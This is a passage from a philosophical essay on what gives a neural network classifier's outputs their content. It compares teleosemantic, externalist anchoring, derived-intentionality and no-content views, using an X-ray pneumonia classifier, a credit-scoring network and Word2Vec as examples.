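Buckner bases content on future rather than past learning. In his theory, a state represents the property it would most probably come to indicate better in its environment if error-correcting learning revised it. In his example, an animal's "duck" state occurs in front of a plastic decoy. The animal has learned to expect quacking and feathers, but neither appears, so it adjusts the state, perhaps by giving more weight to quacking. If such corrections would tend to make the state a better indicator of ducks, it already represents ducks, and the response to the decoy was an error even though the animal could not have told the difference at the time.

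Shea's book gives two arguments against forward-looking functions. The first is that there would be far too many of them, because almost any outcome might prove useful through some chain of accidents. The second is that a future benefit cannot explain why a system does something now, whereas a past benefit can. Buckner's theory partly avoids the first objection because it considers only the most likely course of correction. He also argues that the future does not have to influence the present, because the animal calculates each error from its current predictions and sensations.

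Buckner's theory does not cover ordinary classifiers, because he excludes supervised training, in which an outside source supplies the right answer. In his view, the programmer or "oracle" would then supply what a theory of content has to explain. He prefers networks that predict their own next input and are corrected by the input that arrives. The X-ray classifier was trained on annotations and has no way to detect its errors at hospital C.

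### One weight update

The other four theories apply to a classifier only if training can give it functions. Consider a unit in the X-ray network that has the value 1 when there is a bright patch in the corner of the film and 0 when there isn't. A weight *w* connects the unit to position 1, the position for pneumonia. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that position 0 always scores 0 and that nothing else affects position 1. Gradient descent, the usual method for making the small adjustments that lower the loss, changes this weight by

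Δ*w* = η × *a* × (*y* − *p*)

where *a* is the unit's value, *y* is 1 if the annotation is pneumonia and 0 otherwise, *p* is the softmax value in position 1, and η is a small number that the engineers choose, here 0.1.

| Film | *a* | *y* | *p* before | Change in *w* | *w* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, sick | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | +0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Hospital B, healthy | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.0500 |
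| Hospital A, sick | 1 | 1 | 0.512 | +0.0488 | 0.0988 |
| Hospital A, healthy | 1 | 0 | 0.525 | −0.0525 | 0.0463 |

The first update reduces the loss on the film that produced it from 0.693 to 0.668. The film from hospital B has no effect on this weight because the unit's value is 0. The healthy patient's film from hospital A undoes one of the earlier increases. But four in five of the marked films are annotated 1, so the weight goes up over many films. As *p* rises, each increase gets smaller and each decrease larger. They balance on average when *p* reaches 0.8 and *w* is about 1.39, which is why the screen at hospital A comes to show 80%.

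Training has kept a connection between the patch and position 1 because that connection lowered the loss. If the marker had appeared equally often on films with each annotation, the weight would have stayed near zero. The connection therefore satisfies a formula that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973: doing F is a function of a thing if F results from the thing's being there and the thing is there because it does F. Shea notes that this formula is too generous. A small rock on a river bed may hold a larger rock in place, which in turn keeps the small one where it is, but holding the larger rock in place is hardly the small rock's function. Shea therefore accepts only functions that come from his three stabilizing processes. Training looks like one of these, learning from feedback. However, the formula for Δ*w* contains the annotation and not the disease, so pneumonia affects the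 weight only through what somebody recorded.

### Is training a kind of selection?

Natural selection works on populations. Frogs that catch more flies leave more offspring and pass on the genes behind their eyesight. Gradient descent usually works on a single network and overwrites its old weights with new ones, so no rival networks die out and no weight has descendants. If every function required ancestors and genes, as Neander's definition of an organ's function does, a classifier could not have a function.

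Few teleosemanticists hold learned states to that standard. Dretske relied on conditioning and David Papineau on learning more generally, while Millikan allows for selection among ideas that people pass on to each other. Justin Garson argues that selection does not require copying. He thinks it is enough that some items last and others don't because of what they do, which would cover the way a brain keeps some of its connections and loses others. A network's weights fit this idea fairly well. Training strengthens the connection from the marker, but it raises the connection from a feature unrelated to the annotations about as often as it lowers it, with little net effect. The useless connection still remains, so the weights differ in strength rather than survival, and Garson's idea has to be extended somewhat to cover them.

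A harder objection is that gradient descent doesn't work by trial and error. A rat has to press the lever before the food can reward it, whereas gradient descent calculates which change to a weight would help and makes it before the network has processed any film with the new value. At that point, the new value hasn't yet done anything that could explain why it is there.

Shea's definition partly meets this objection. It covers learning from near misses, where an outcome close to the target makes the target more likely next time, and learning from bad results, as when a rat in a water maze learns to reach a hidden platform because it dislikes swimming. A move from 0.500 to 0.512 on a sick patient's film resembles a nearer miss. The calculated changes also have to survive training on later films. A connection that kept raising the loss would not have kept its strength, so after thousands of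 films its strength depends on how the network performed with similar values. This reply doesn't apply to a network that has had only one update. There is no sharp threshold for how many updates are enough, and Shea accepts that stabilization comes in degrees.

Biologists can also ask what the heart contributed to survival, as opposed to the liver. The contributions of a network's parts are harder to separate. *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) describes how training adjusts all the weights to get one input right while preserving the right answers to the others. A weight may be useful only because of the values of thousands of other weights. But Shea gives functions to the outputs of whole systems, and he treats the patterns of activity across each layer, not single units, as the representations. We don't need to find a function for every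 weight to say what an output state represents.

The X-ray classifier may still fail Shea's test for another reason. His robustness condition requires a system to be sensitive to several kinds of input. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this condition, but one that also responds to light barely does. The classifier responds to a single bright patch, so on this account it arguably has no task function. Shea also requires robustness of designed systems, so its engineers' intentions would not give it one. A network that combined many different signs in the lungs would pass, so in this respect the simplified example is less favourable to teleosemantics than a real classifier would be.

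The engineers' intentions complicate this view. They wanted a pneumonia detector, and they chose the films, the loss and when to stop training. Shea counts deliberate design as a source of functions, but he sets it aside when he explains where content first comes from, because a designer's plans already have content. If a classifier's functions came only from its makers' plans, its outputs would get their content from people, much as the display label does. Functions that come from feedback depend instead on what training rewarded, which may not be what the engineers intended.

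Even if training gives a network functions, some philosophers doubt that functions are the right basis for content. Rupert objects that cognitive science explains many things that are neither successes nor failures. For example, people asked to list furniture are more likely to write "lamp" if they have just seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it, and it is hard to say what would count as success there. This objection has less force for classifiers, because the loss defines success precisely. Tyler Burge's objection applies more directly. He argues that teleosemantic theories attribute representations to plants and bacteria, where talk of representation explains nothing that a causal description does not. Similarly, someone who knows the value of *w* and the brightness of the patch can predict the X-ray classifier's output without treating it as a representation. Shea would reply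 that such a description leaves out why the system succeeds, which depends on its relation to things beyond the film.

### Chance weights and copied weights

The best-known objection to historical theories is a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson. Particles in a swamp come together by coincidence to form an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman behaves as Davidson does, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so the standard theories imply that his brain has no functions and his thoughts are about nothing, which many people find absurd.

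The equivalent for a classifier is a randomly generated file of weights that happens to match a trained network's file exactly. For a network the size of ResNet-50, at 32 bits per weight, the chance of this is about 1 in 2 to the power of 819 million. On the historical theories, the trained network's outputs would represent something and the random network's would not, although both would give the same scores for every film and no test on the two files could distinguish them.

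When hospital C buys the program, it receives a copy of the weights. The copy was never trained on the hospital's computer, but its weights have their values because those values lowered the loss during training on the engineers' machine. The copy therefore indirectly has the history that the theory requires, just as a newborn frog's eyes have functions before it has caught a fly. Davidson's story accordingly specifies that no machine copied Swampman from him. A historical theory thus has to treat a copy of the trained weights differently from an identical file that was not copied from them.

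Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman's thoughts lack content and argue that our intuition misleads us. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, even though such water was impossible, and a Swampman with thoughts may be impossible too. Papineau replies that teleosemantics describes what representation is in the actual world, so a merely possible creature cannot refute it. Others have dropped the historical account of function. Bence Nanay, for instance, ties a trait's function to what would contribute to the organism's fitness. The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* would grant Swampman meaningful thoughts because we can understand them well as optimized to match the world, just as we can explain a grandmaster's moves by the wish to win.

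On Shea's theory, recent learning and recent survival count as history, so Swampman can acquire functions as he finds food and learns his way around. A classifier with frozen weights can't acquire them this way, because it does not learn and isn't an organism with a life to preserve. The random file could get functions only from people who find it and use it.

The idea that representation depends on history is easier to accept for the file than for Swampman. Much of Swampman's appeal comes from the thought that he would be conscious, and that if something looks red to him, he must be representing it as red. Few people think this way about an X-ray program. The example still shows a practical drawback of teleosemantics. On this view, an engineer who wants to know what an output represents needs the network's training records as well as the network itself.

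### Who uses the output?

Millikan's theory requires a consumer, and a classifier has several candidates. One is the loss function, which receives every output during training and gives a low loss only when the output corresponds to the annotation. If the loss function is the consumer, a high output means something like "this film's annotation is 1". But the loss function already receives the annotation as an input, so it doesn't need the output to indicate it. A beaver that dives at the sound of a slap relies on the slap for information about danger, whereas the loss function only scores the output. The loss function is also absent when the program runs at a hospital, although this matters less to a theory on which content depends on the past.

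A later program that uses the output fits Millikan's account better. Suppose hospital A uses the output to move patients with high scores to the front of the queue, and keeps doing so because sick people then get treatment sooner. Those successes depended on the patients having pneumonia, so by Millikan's reasoning the output represents pneumonia, even though the network responds only to the marker. When the hospital first installs the queueing program, however, the program has no actual history of success, so its function can come only from whoever designed it. A hospital may also use the same output differently later.

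Most people would think of the doctor as the consumer. Millikan's theory covers signals between individuals as well as signals inside a brain, and the two sides can come to work together as the doctor learns from experience when to trust the screen and the manufacturer adjusts the program in response to complaints. But the doctor reads a word, not the number in position 1, and she understands the word because she speaks English. Her success may therefore be better evidence about the content of the display label than about that of the output state behind it.

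Shea avoids the question by leaving consumers out of his account, because he thinks many brain systems are too interconnected to divide neatly into a part that makes representations and a part that uses them. For the X-ray classifier, this means we don't have to choose between the queue and the doctor as the consumer. We still have to decide where the system ends, because whether it succeeds may depend on whether its task is to match an annotation or to get a patient treated.

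### A worked case: Word2Vec

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory applies a consumer-based theory in detail to one training algorithm. An earlier talk with the same title, Mallory (2023), identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and his colleagues published in 2013. Word2Vec turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding. In one version, the training program hides a word in a stretch of text and has a small network predict it from the words around it. The network averages the vectors of the surrounding words and passes the result to a final layer that scores every word in the vocabulary. After each attempt, gradient descent adjusts both the vectors and the final layer.

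Nobody tells the program what any word means. But "coffee" and "tea" both tend to appear near words like "cup", "drink" and "hot", so giving them similar vectors helps with the predictions. *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (2019) describes the crucial property of such methods as giving similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts.

In Millikan's terms, the natural consumer here is the final layer, which uses the vectors to make predictions. Training shaped the vectors and the final layer together, much as natural selection shaped the slap and the dive. For the predictions to succeed, the vector for "coffee" had to correspond to facts about which words appear around "coffee". Facts about coffee itself, such as its taste or whether it keeps people awake, mattered only as far as they affected what people wrote. This fits Mallory's conclusion that the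 descriptive content of the vectors consists of facts about the contexts in which words appear.

Mallory classes word vectors as pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's name for representations that describe and direct at the same time. A beaver's tail slap is arguably one, since it both reports danger and prompts other beavers to dive. A word vector's directive side is presumably its part in steering the prediction. Mallory also argues that the vectors meet Millikan's requirement that changes in a representation correspond to changes in what it represents. In Millikan's favourite example, the honeybee's dance, a different angle stands for a different direction to the nectar. Similarly, a different word vector stands for a different pattern of contexts. Mallory distinguishes the content of a whole vector from the contents of its features, so the analysis does not have to find the whole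 vector's meaning in each feature.

The result is modest, since a vector for "coffee" that represents facts about text does not represent coffee. But it is more secure than anything we could say about the X-ray classifier's output on the same theory. The vectors lie inside the network, and a trained layer after them depends on them. The X-ray classifier also has inner states that its last layer uses, or "consumes". But no later part of the network uses its output, so on a consumer-based theory, the consumer has to be in the training program or at the hospital.

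## The externalist view: an output means what its makers and users anchored it to

Externalism is the claim that what a word or thought means depends partly on facts outside the person who uses it. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam in which an ant crawling along a beach happens to trace the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned". The ant hasn't said anything about Nero because nothing connects it to him, unlike a student who writes the same sentence after a lecture on Rome. Cappelen and Dever argue that a classifier's output likewise gets its content from a history that connects it, through people, to a property.

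### Why the weights cannot answer Lucie

Lucie's second question to the bank was what gave her score of 550 its meaning. Philosophers call theories that try to answer such questions metasemantics. The bank tried to answer by showing her how the network worked.

Cappelen and Dever compare the bank's attempt to looking for the value of a banknote in the note itself. Studying the paper and ink won't reveal what the note can buy, because that depends on who issued it and whether shops accept it. A government can make a note worthless by withdrawing it, even though the paper stays the same. Similarly, someone could know all 150,000 of SmartCredit's weights without knowing whether 550 stands for the chance that Lucie will repay, the amount the bank can expect to lose on her, or the opinion a human assessor would have formed.

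Grindrod accepts that inspecting a system may not settle whether its outputs mean anything, but warns that we still can't ignore what is inside it, because externalism implies only that outside facts play some part. The banknote comparison supports this warning, since a blank sheet of paper from the same printer is not money. Similarly, if SmartCredit's training had failed so badly that every customer scored 550, its history would hardly be enough to make that number represent creditworthiness.

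### From baptism to training

Cappelen and Dever take their model from Saul Kripke's account of names, which he gave in lectures in 1970 and later published as *Naming and Necessity*. A name starts with what Kripke calls a baptism. Parents, for instance, decide to call the baby in front of them Ada. They use the name with friends, who use it with others. Decades later, a stranger who has heard only false stories about Ada can still talk about her, because his use of the name goes back through a chain of speakers to the baptism.

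Kripke gave a similar account of words for kinds of thing. People attached the word "gold" to some samples, and it applies to whatever has the same underlying nature. A prospector who calls a lump of pyrite "gold" is therefore wrong, even if neither he nor anyone he knows could tell the difference. This account is useful for a theory of classifiers because it explains how a word's meaning can differ from the way people use it, which includes their mistakes.

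Neither the baptism nor the chain in Kripke's account directly fits a network. Whoever performs a baptism attends to something and decides to name it, but SmartCredit doesn't decide anything. Each later speaker in the chain intends to use the name as the previous speaker did, but SmartCredit has no intentions about other speakers. Its output is also a number shaped by training, not a name it picked up in conversation.

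Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, a later paper, describe how their book deals with such mismatches. They make the theory more abstract by removing the details that apply only to humans. The baptism matters because it ties a word to a thing through contact with examples, and training on coded cases can do the same for an output. For SmartCredit, this involves three steps:

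1. Human assessors examine past customers and code each one, for example as high risk or not.
2. Training adjusts the weights until the output follows the codes fairly well, with a scoring rule serving as the loss.
3. The output is then anchored to the property that the assessors were coding, and it keeps this content when the bank applies the network to new customers.

The third step makes error possible. If SmartCredit gives a high-risk new customer a low-risk score, the score is false, just as the prospector's "gold" is false of pyrite. The assessors can also make mistakes, and Cappelen and Dever discuss training data with miscoded cases.

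In the X-ray example, the staff who wrote the annotations were recording pneumonia and may never have noticed the marker. If their annotations anchor the output, a high output represents pneumonia and is false of the 100 healthy patients at hospital A. The informational theories gave the opposite result because, under them, what an output represents depends on what it correlates with most closely, regardless of what the people who prepared the examples were doing.

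On the externalist view, an output can represent a disease that the network can't detect. Externalists accept something similar about people. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred only to elms, because he belonged to a community that included people who could.

### How an output makes a claim about Lucie

Anchoring connects an output to a property, such as being high risk, but this isn't enough to make the output true or false. A piece of paper with "Lucie" on one line and "high risk" on the next might be a claim about her, a question, or two unrelated notes. For the output to be true or false of Lucie, the system has to apply the property to her, which philosophers call predication.

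Cappelen and Dever explain predication by function, borrowing from teleosemantic theories. On some other theories, predication is an act that a mind performs, so SmartCredit could not predicate anything. On their view, an output predicates high risk of a customer if its function in the system is to apply that property to the customer whose records were entered. They treat designers' intentions as one possible source of this function. Their account combines a Kripkean explanation of which property the output concerns with a functional explanation of why the output counts as a claim.

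### Two scoring rules and two contents

In the second step, a scoring rule compares outputs with codes, and engineers have several rules to choose from. Cappelen and Dever compare the Brier score, named after a meteorologist who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950, with log-loss. Let *p*ⱼ be the value in position *j*, and let *y*ⱼ be 1 for the position that matches the code and 0 for every other position. Then

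Brier penalty = Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)²

log-loss = −log₁₀ *p*

Log-loss is the usual training loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the value in the matching position. Cappelen and Dever's figures use base-10 logarithms instead of natural ones, which divides every loss by about 2.3 and leaves the comparison unchanged.

Suppose a customer is high risk, but the network gives her a 0.01 chance of being high risk and therefore a 0.99 chance of being low risk. The Brier penalty is (0.01 − 1)² + (0.99 − 0)² = 1.9602.

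| Output for "high risk" | Brier penalty | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.996002 | 3 |

The Brier score is almost the same for these mistakes, and with two categories it cannot exceed 2. Log-loss rises by half and has no upper limit, so it penalises extreme confidence in a wrong answer much more heavily.

Cappelen and Dever use the example of bitcoin speculators to show that two rules can give the same output different contents. SmartCredit's high values might mean that a customer is likely to miss payments, or that her income is too small for the loan. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that most customers have both properties or neither, but four have only one. One is a bitcoin speculator with a large salary who is likely to lose everything and stop paying. The other three are pensioners with small incomes who never miss a payment, because their families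 help. SmartCredit gives the speculator 0.001 and each pensioner 0.3.

| Candidate content | Total Brier penalty | Total log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to miss payments | 2.54 | 3.46 |
| Income too small for the loan | 2.94 | 1.57 |

The outputs fit "likely to miss payments" better by the Brier score and "income too small" better by log-loss. The speculator's 0.001 is a bad mistake on the first reading and accurate on the second, though the network's weights and outputs are the same on both. If SmartCredit's codes had recorded missed payments, the history would settle which reading is right. But the codes were scores from human assessors, who may have had both properties in mind.

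The choice of rule may make less difference during training than these figures suggest. The X-ray classifier minimized its log-loss with outputs that matched the true proportions of pneumonia, and the same outputs would have minimized its Brier penalty. A flexible network with plenty of examples would therefore end up with much the same outputs whichever rule the engineers used. The rules lead to different outputs when the network is too simple to match the proportions or the engineers stop training early. They can also give different results, as in the table, when a philosopher uses them to decide which property the finished outputs fit.

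### The content that gives users most knowledge

We can't tell from SmartCredit's weights which scoring rule determines its content. Cappelen and Dever choose the rule whose resulting content would give the output's users the most knowledge. The philosopher Timothy Williamson had proposed a similar principle for interpreting people, on which we should prefer the interpretation that credits them with the most knowledge. Lucky guesses don't count in an interpretation's favour, because they are true beliefs but not knowledge.

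A loan officer wants to know whether an applicant will repay. If a high value means that she is likely to miss payments, the officer can learn this about thousands of applicants and will be wrong about a few, including the speculator. The officer would learn little if it meant that her income is too small, because the income is already on the application form. So in this example the principle favours "likely to miss payments", and with it the rule based on the Brier score.

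The principle suits machines better than it might seem to, because it doesn't require the network to know anything. In the later paper, Cappelen and Dever remark that AI systems may be tools for expanding our knowledge more than possessors of their own. This also explains why an output's meaning would matter, since people consult a classifier to learn something they don't know.

How to measure knowledge is less clear. One content might give the bank many small facts about its customers, while another might give it a few facts that prevent a disaster. Users also differ in what they already know. An insurer that buys SmartCredit may already know how reliably each customer pays, and so learn more if the output is about income. The principle then seems to give the same output two contents, or a content that depends on who most of the users are. Cappelen and Dever could restrict the principle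 to the users for whom the engineers built the program, but this would make the engineers' intentions more important to the account than they first seemed.

### Borrowing content from the designers

A simpler explanation is that the output gets its content directly from those intentions. A knot in a handkerchief can mean that it is someone's birthday because the person who tied it decided that it would. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. On this view, when SmartCredit's output is that Lucie is high risk, the programmer is making that claim through the machine, as an author makes claims through a printed book.

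One advantage of this view is that it requires no baptism, scoring rule or theory of function. It also leaves room for error, since a knot can mean that a birthday is this week when it is really next week. And it explains why the designers seem well placed to tell Lucie what her score means.

Cappelen and Dever reply with the example of a perverse programmer, like the one who made a skin-cancer program print verdicts of murder. On the simple view, his edit would have changed what the output meant. A defender of that view can answer that the intentions that matter are those of the people who designed and trained the network, and that the man who later edited the screen was only playing a trick.

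One difficulty with that answer is that the engineer who builds a skin-cancer program may have only a vague idea of what "malignant" means. She intends the output to mean whatever dermatologists mean by the word, so its content depends on the dermatologists and their training as well as on her. This is close to Kripke's account of names, in which reference is passed along a chain of speakers.

The two views differ most clearly when training doesn't go as the designers intended. Suppose a team tries to build a pneumonia detector, but someone loads the wrong folder, and the network trains on films that radiologists have coded for broken ribs and becomes good at finding them. If its content comes from the team's plan, a high output represents pneumonia and is usually false. If its content comes from the coded cases, a high output represents a broken rib and is usually true. Most engineers who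 discovered the mix-up would probably say they had accidentally built a rib-fracture detector, which favours the anchoring view.

The contrast is less sharp in ordinary cases, because anchoring also depends on intentions. The assessors intended their codes to record something, and Cappelen and Dever allow designers' intentions to supply the function behind predication. Grindrod mentions Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's proposal to call meaning "basic" only when the words are produced by someone with beliefs, desires and intentions, and "derived" otherwise. By that definition, a classifier's output has at most derived meaning, however its engineers trained it.

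Grindrod himself argues that a language model, a network that produces text, can use words meaningfully in a non-derivative sense without such mental states, by relying on a language that already exists. He draws on Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes the people who establish and maintain a naming practice from those who merely use the name. On this account, a language model can use a name but can't help establish the practice. The argument doesn't apply well to a classifier's output state because the value in position 1, unlike the word "pneumonia" on the screen, doesn't belong to any existing language.

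### What the words on the screen contribute

If a classifier's output means what its programmer uses it to say, the display label is the clearest statement of that meaning. In the simplest form of this derived view, the label determines what the output means, so changing the label changes the meaning. If the meaning depends instead on what the original designers intended, the label is evidence of that intention.

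On the anchoring account, the label is also evidence, but of what happened in training. It is like the handwritten name on a spice jar, which is usually right because the person who filled the jar wrote it. But writing "paprika" on a jar of cumin doesn't change the spice. In a later paper, Cappelen and Dever stress how weak this evidence can be. They write that, without a controversial argument about what fixes meaning, the appearance of the text "Lucie is high risk" does not establish that the output means that Lucie is high risk.

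Cappelen and Dever's principle about knowledge may give the label a larger role. A loan officer can't learn much from a bare 0.3. She learns about repayment because she reads on the screen that the number concerns repayment. If the right content is the one that gives users the most knowledge, the words that guide their beliefs seem to help fix it. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the principle compares what users would learn if they understood the output correctly, and that the label only helps them understand it. The label would then remain only evidence of the content, but the principle would be harder to apply, because we would have to work out what users could learn and not just what they do learn.

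### Does the account assume what it should explain?

In a review for the *Philosophical Quarterly*, Nikhil Mahant says the book's "essential premise" is that the outputs of neural networks seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human utterances. The book then tries to explain how the outputs come to have these contents. Cappelen and Dever openly start from an assumption of this kind. But someone like Alfred, who thinks the output is only a useful number, can object that they have assumed what they needed to show. A theory of how training selects one content over another gives him no reason to believe there is any content to select.

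They can reply that Kripke also began by assuming that names refer to people. His account gained support because it explained how speakers with false beliefs about someone could still talk about her. An account of outputs could likewise gain support by explaining how a score can be false and why a prank with the display doesn't change what the network detects. But the reply is weaker for outputs than for names, because hardly anyone doubts that "Ada" refers to Ada, while Alfred disputes the content of an output.

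The coded cases raise another worry about circularity. An assessor's code means high risk because the assessor used it to record high risk, so the account explains the content of outputs by the content of human thoughts. This isn't strictly circular if the thoughts get their content in some other way. But it makes the project less ambitious than Dretske's or Millikan's, neither of which explained content that way.

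Another review, Mścisławski's *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, describes the book as a thorough analysis of a wide range of philosophical frameworks, from Kripke's work to a critique of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' results understandable to people. These frameworks can conflict. In the case of the wrong folder, the coded films anchor the output to broken ribs, but if the team's intentions determine the output's function, that function is to apply "pneumonia" to patients. The account then needs a rule for which takes priority.

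### Contents that people lack

In the book, Cappelen and Dever adapt theories of human meaning to machines. In the later paper, they consider whether some AI systems might have "alien contents", meaning contents that no human language can express. They say the discussion is exploratory and that they want only to show that such contents are possible.

Cappelen and Dever do not expect every AI system's output to have an unfamiliar content. A credit program or a tumour detector answers a question that people have already put in their own terms, so its designers want its output to have a familiar content. A program that searches for unknown patterns is different. Cappelen and Dever imagine a town where people have begun to die younger and nobody can work out why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and it identifies a crucial factor.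 It lists some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system as carriers. The factor could be a parasite that we can already name, or something that fits none of our categories. In the second case, the designers had no concept of the factor, so they could not have intended the output to mean it, and nobody could have coded examples of it in advance. This makes the output's meaning hard to explain by either derived intentionality or anchoring to coded cases.

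Even here, we know that the output sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-drawing program that keeps changing its methods until it mixes distances, dates and political relations in ways that people can't interpret. Its outputs might not have the structure of a subject and a property. They add that this could be true even of outputs in fluent English. The sentences of a language model such as GPT-3 might, for instance, express constraints on probabilities rather than claims that are true or false.

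Translation would not help, because it requires both sides to have the same content. Donald Davidson and W. V. Quine held that we can interpret strangers by working out what they believe and want from how they behave. Cappelen and Dever object that we might use this method and find a system sorting things intelligently into categories that match none of ours, and that many AI systems have nothing like desires and only something loosely like beliefs.

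They propose two other ways to understand such outputs. One is bridging, in which we find a content of our own that is close enough to the alien one or overlaps with it, as a verbal description captures part of what a painting shows. Where there is no overlap, we can look for a content that plays a similar role. Someone who says "ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, but a listener who takes her to be reporting pain will understand her well enough. Such a bridge is harder to build to a machine, because our ideas about the role of content come from what it does for people, such as explaining their actions.

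The other is integration, in which people adopt the machine's category as their own. Suppose a system flashes a red light at certain things, and we introduce the word "gloobish" for them. We could define it as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", which makes the machine part of the word's meaning. Or we could use the machine only to fix which property we are naming, as people used samples to fix the meaning of "gold". If engineers later retrained the system to flash at something else, "gloobish" would apply to the new things under the first definition but keep its old meaning under the second.

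## The view that the output has no content of its own

When the needle of a barometer drops, people who know how barometers work expect rain. If the day stays dry, their expectation was false, but the needle only responded to air pressure. Alfred, the engineer in Cappelen and Dever's book, thinks of classifiers in much the same way. On his view, the X-ray network is an instrument, its output is a reading, and only people's beliefs and words about a patient can be true or false.

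Supporters of the other three views can agree about the weights, the X-rays, the diagnoses and the training history and still disagree about whether a high output represents the marker or pneumonia. No further X-ray would show which of them is right. Alfred can therefore argue that there is no fact about which one the output represents.

Alfred's view also keeps the facts a hospital needs, because the network still has an error rate relative to a purpose. For someone looking for pneumonia, it is wrong in 20% of the 1,000 cases. For someone checking whether technicians used the marker, it is never wrong. If the output has a single content, at most one of these figures measures how often the network misrepresents. On Alfred's view, both are correct error rates for their purposes, just as a knife can be good for cutting bread and bad for cutting meat. He holds that the network made no false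 claim about the 100 healthy patients at hospital A, although the word on the screen was false of them, and so was the belief of any doctor who trusted it.

### Hammers, beeps and tree rings

Cappelen and Dever test this position in a dialogue between Alfred and a philosopher. Alfred first attributes all the content to the doctor, who tells a patient that a mole is probably malignant. The philosopher finds it a strange coincidence that the doctor's meaning matches the printout so well. Alfred answers that it is no coincidence, because the designers chose helpful words for the screen. He then attributes the content to the programmer, but the prank with the murder verdicts raises a problem for that view. Eventually he compares the program to a hammer, which drives nails without meaning anything.

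The philosopher objects that we don't learn anything from a hammer, whereas we consult a diagnostic program to find something out, as we do when we read a sentence, so we need to know what its output means. This objection counts against comparing the program to a hammer, but not to a barometer, which we also consult to find something out. People likewise learn a tree's age from its rings, but the rings mean that age only in Grice's natural sense, in which nothing can mean something false.

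Alfred also has a more radical answer. If a program beeps when a pedestrian steps into the road, he doesn't care what the driver believes as long as she swerves. The philosopher replies that we could treat people this way too, as obstacles to steer around, so we have no more reason to give up talk of content for programs than for people. But someone who thinks of classifiers as instruments can accept that the driver has beliefs and deny only that the beep has content. Cappelen and Dever suggest that we take content seriously in people because it helps us make sense of their complicated behaviour, and they think some AI systems behave in complicated enough ways to deserve the same treatment. A network that chooses between two positions based on a bright patch is not a persuasive example of such a system.

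### Reliable at detecting what?

At the end of the book, Cappelen and Dever admit that the dialogue didn't give Alfred his best position, which they then formulate and call No-Content-Just-Evidence. On this view, once training has made a classifier reliable, we can treat its output as evidence and form beliefs from it without supposing that the output is about anything.

In the X-ray example, a high output is strong evidence of pneumonia for a doctor who doesn't know which of the two original hospitals a film came from, but no evidence for one who knows it came from hospital A. The strength of evidence normally depends on what a person already knows, whereas on the anchoring account the content would be pneumonia for both doctors.

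Cappelen and Dever object to the view's use of the word "reliable". They imagine StopSignDetector, a network that makes a red light blink, which engineers have trained on one pile of photographs with stop signs and one without. The network responds to some property of the pixels, which they call S and which is probably too complicated for anybody to grasp. Training shows only that most pictures in the first pile have S and most in the second lack it, not that S will accompany stop signs in new pictures. Two networks trained on the same piles can sort new pictures differently, so they must be responding to different properties. Alterations too slight for people to notice can also break the connection between S and stop signs. Calling the network a reliable stop-sign detector, or calling one of its outputs a "misclassification", therefore assumes an answer to the question of what it detects.

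The argument succeeds against anyone who infers reliability from training results alone. Hospital C's managers would make this mistake if they bought the X-ray program because it was right about 800 of 1,000 films. But they could test it on 200 of their own patients whose diagnoses they know, and find that it does no better than chance. For this test they have to decide that they want to find pneumonia, but not what the output represents. A forest ranger can likewise measure how often smoke comes from a fire without asking what smoke represents. The objection then becomes the general problem of why a correlation that held in past cases should hold in new ones. Giving the output a content doesn't solve that problem, since an output that represents pneumonia can be wrong half the time.

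Cappelen and Dever conjecture, without claiming to have refuted the evidence view, that a satisfactory account of reliability, one that explains dispositions and how they support evidence, would come so close to a theory of content that the two approaches would merge. The conjecture has something in its favour, because such an account would have to explain why a correlation persists, as Dretske's later theory of information does. However, one output can be evidence for a marker, a hospital, a disease and a patient's age at once, to different degrees. A theory of content has to determine which of these the output represents and explain how the output can be false. An account of reliability could be complete without doing either, since evidence can mislead people without being false.

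They also argue from the need for explanation. A bank customer who gets a high-risk score deserves a justification, and they say there is nothing to justify unless the system has claimed that she is high risk. Alfred can answer that the bank refused the loan, so the bank made the claim and owes her the reasons.

### Responding and representing

Neuroscientists often call a nerve cell a detector because it responds reliably to an edge or a fly. In *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey (2007) asks what a state has to do inside a physical system to count as a representation, and calls this the job description challenge. If a biologist says that some structure is a pump, we expect an explanation of how it moves material. If it only absorbs a chemical, it is a sponge. Likewise, a state that represents something must have a content that matters to how the system uses it.

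In *The receptor notion and its problems*, a later chapter of the same book, Ramsey argues that detectors fail this challenge. Akagi, in *Representation re construed*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of a gun. If a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it, the gun's firing pin represents the state of the trigger. Akagi's full paper, *Representation Re-construed*, adds two more of Ramsey's examples, in which rusting iron would represent water and oxygen, and smoke would represent fire.

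Ramsey was writing about theories of the mind, but the argument carries over to classifiers. The marker changes the X-ray network's output as dependably as the trigger moves the firing pin. Softmax and the label map then process the scores in the same way whether a high score correlates with pneumonia, a marker or nothing in particular, so nothing in the program depends on what the score is about. According to Ramsey, a compass serves as a representation because someone learns directions from its needle, and driftwood on an empty beach represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. By that standard, the network's output can become a representation when a doctor consults it, so the argument rules out only content that the output has on its own.

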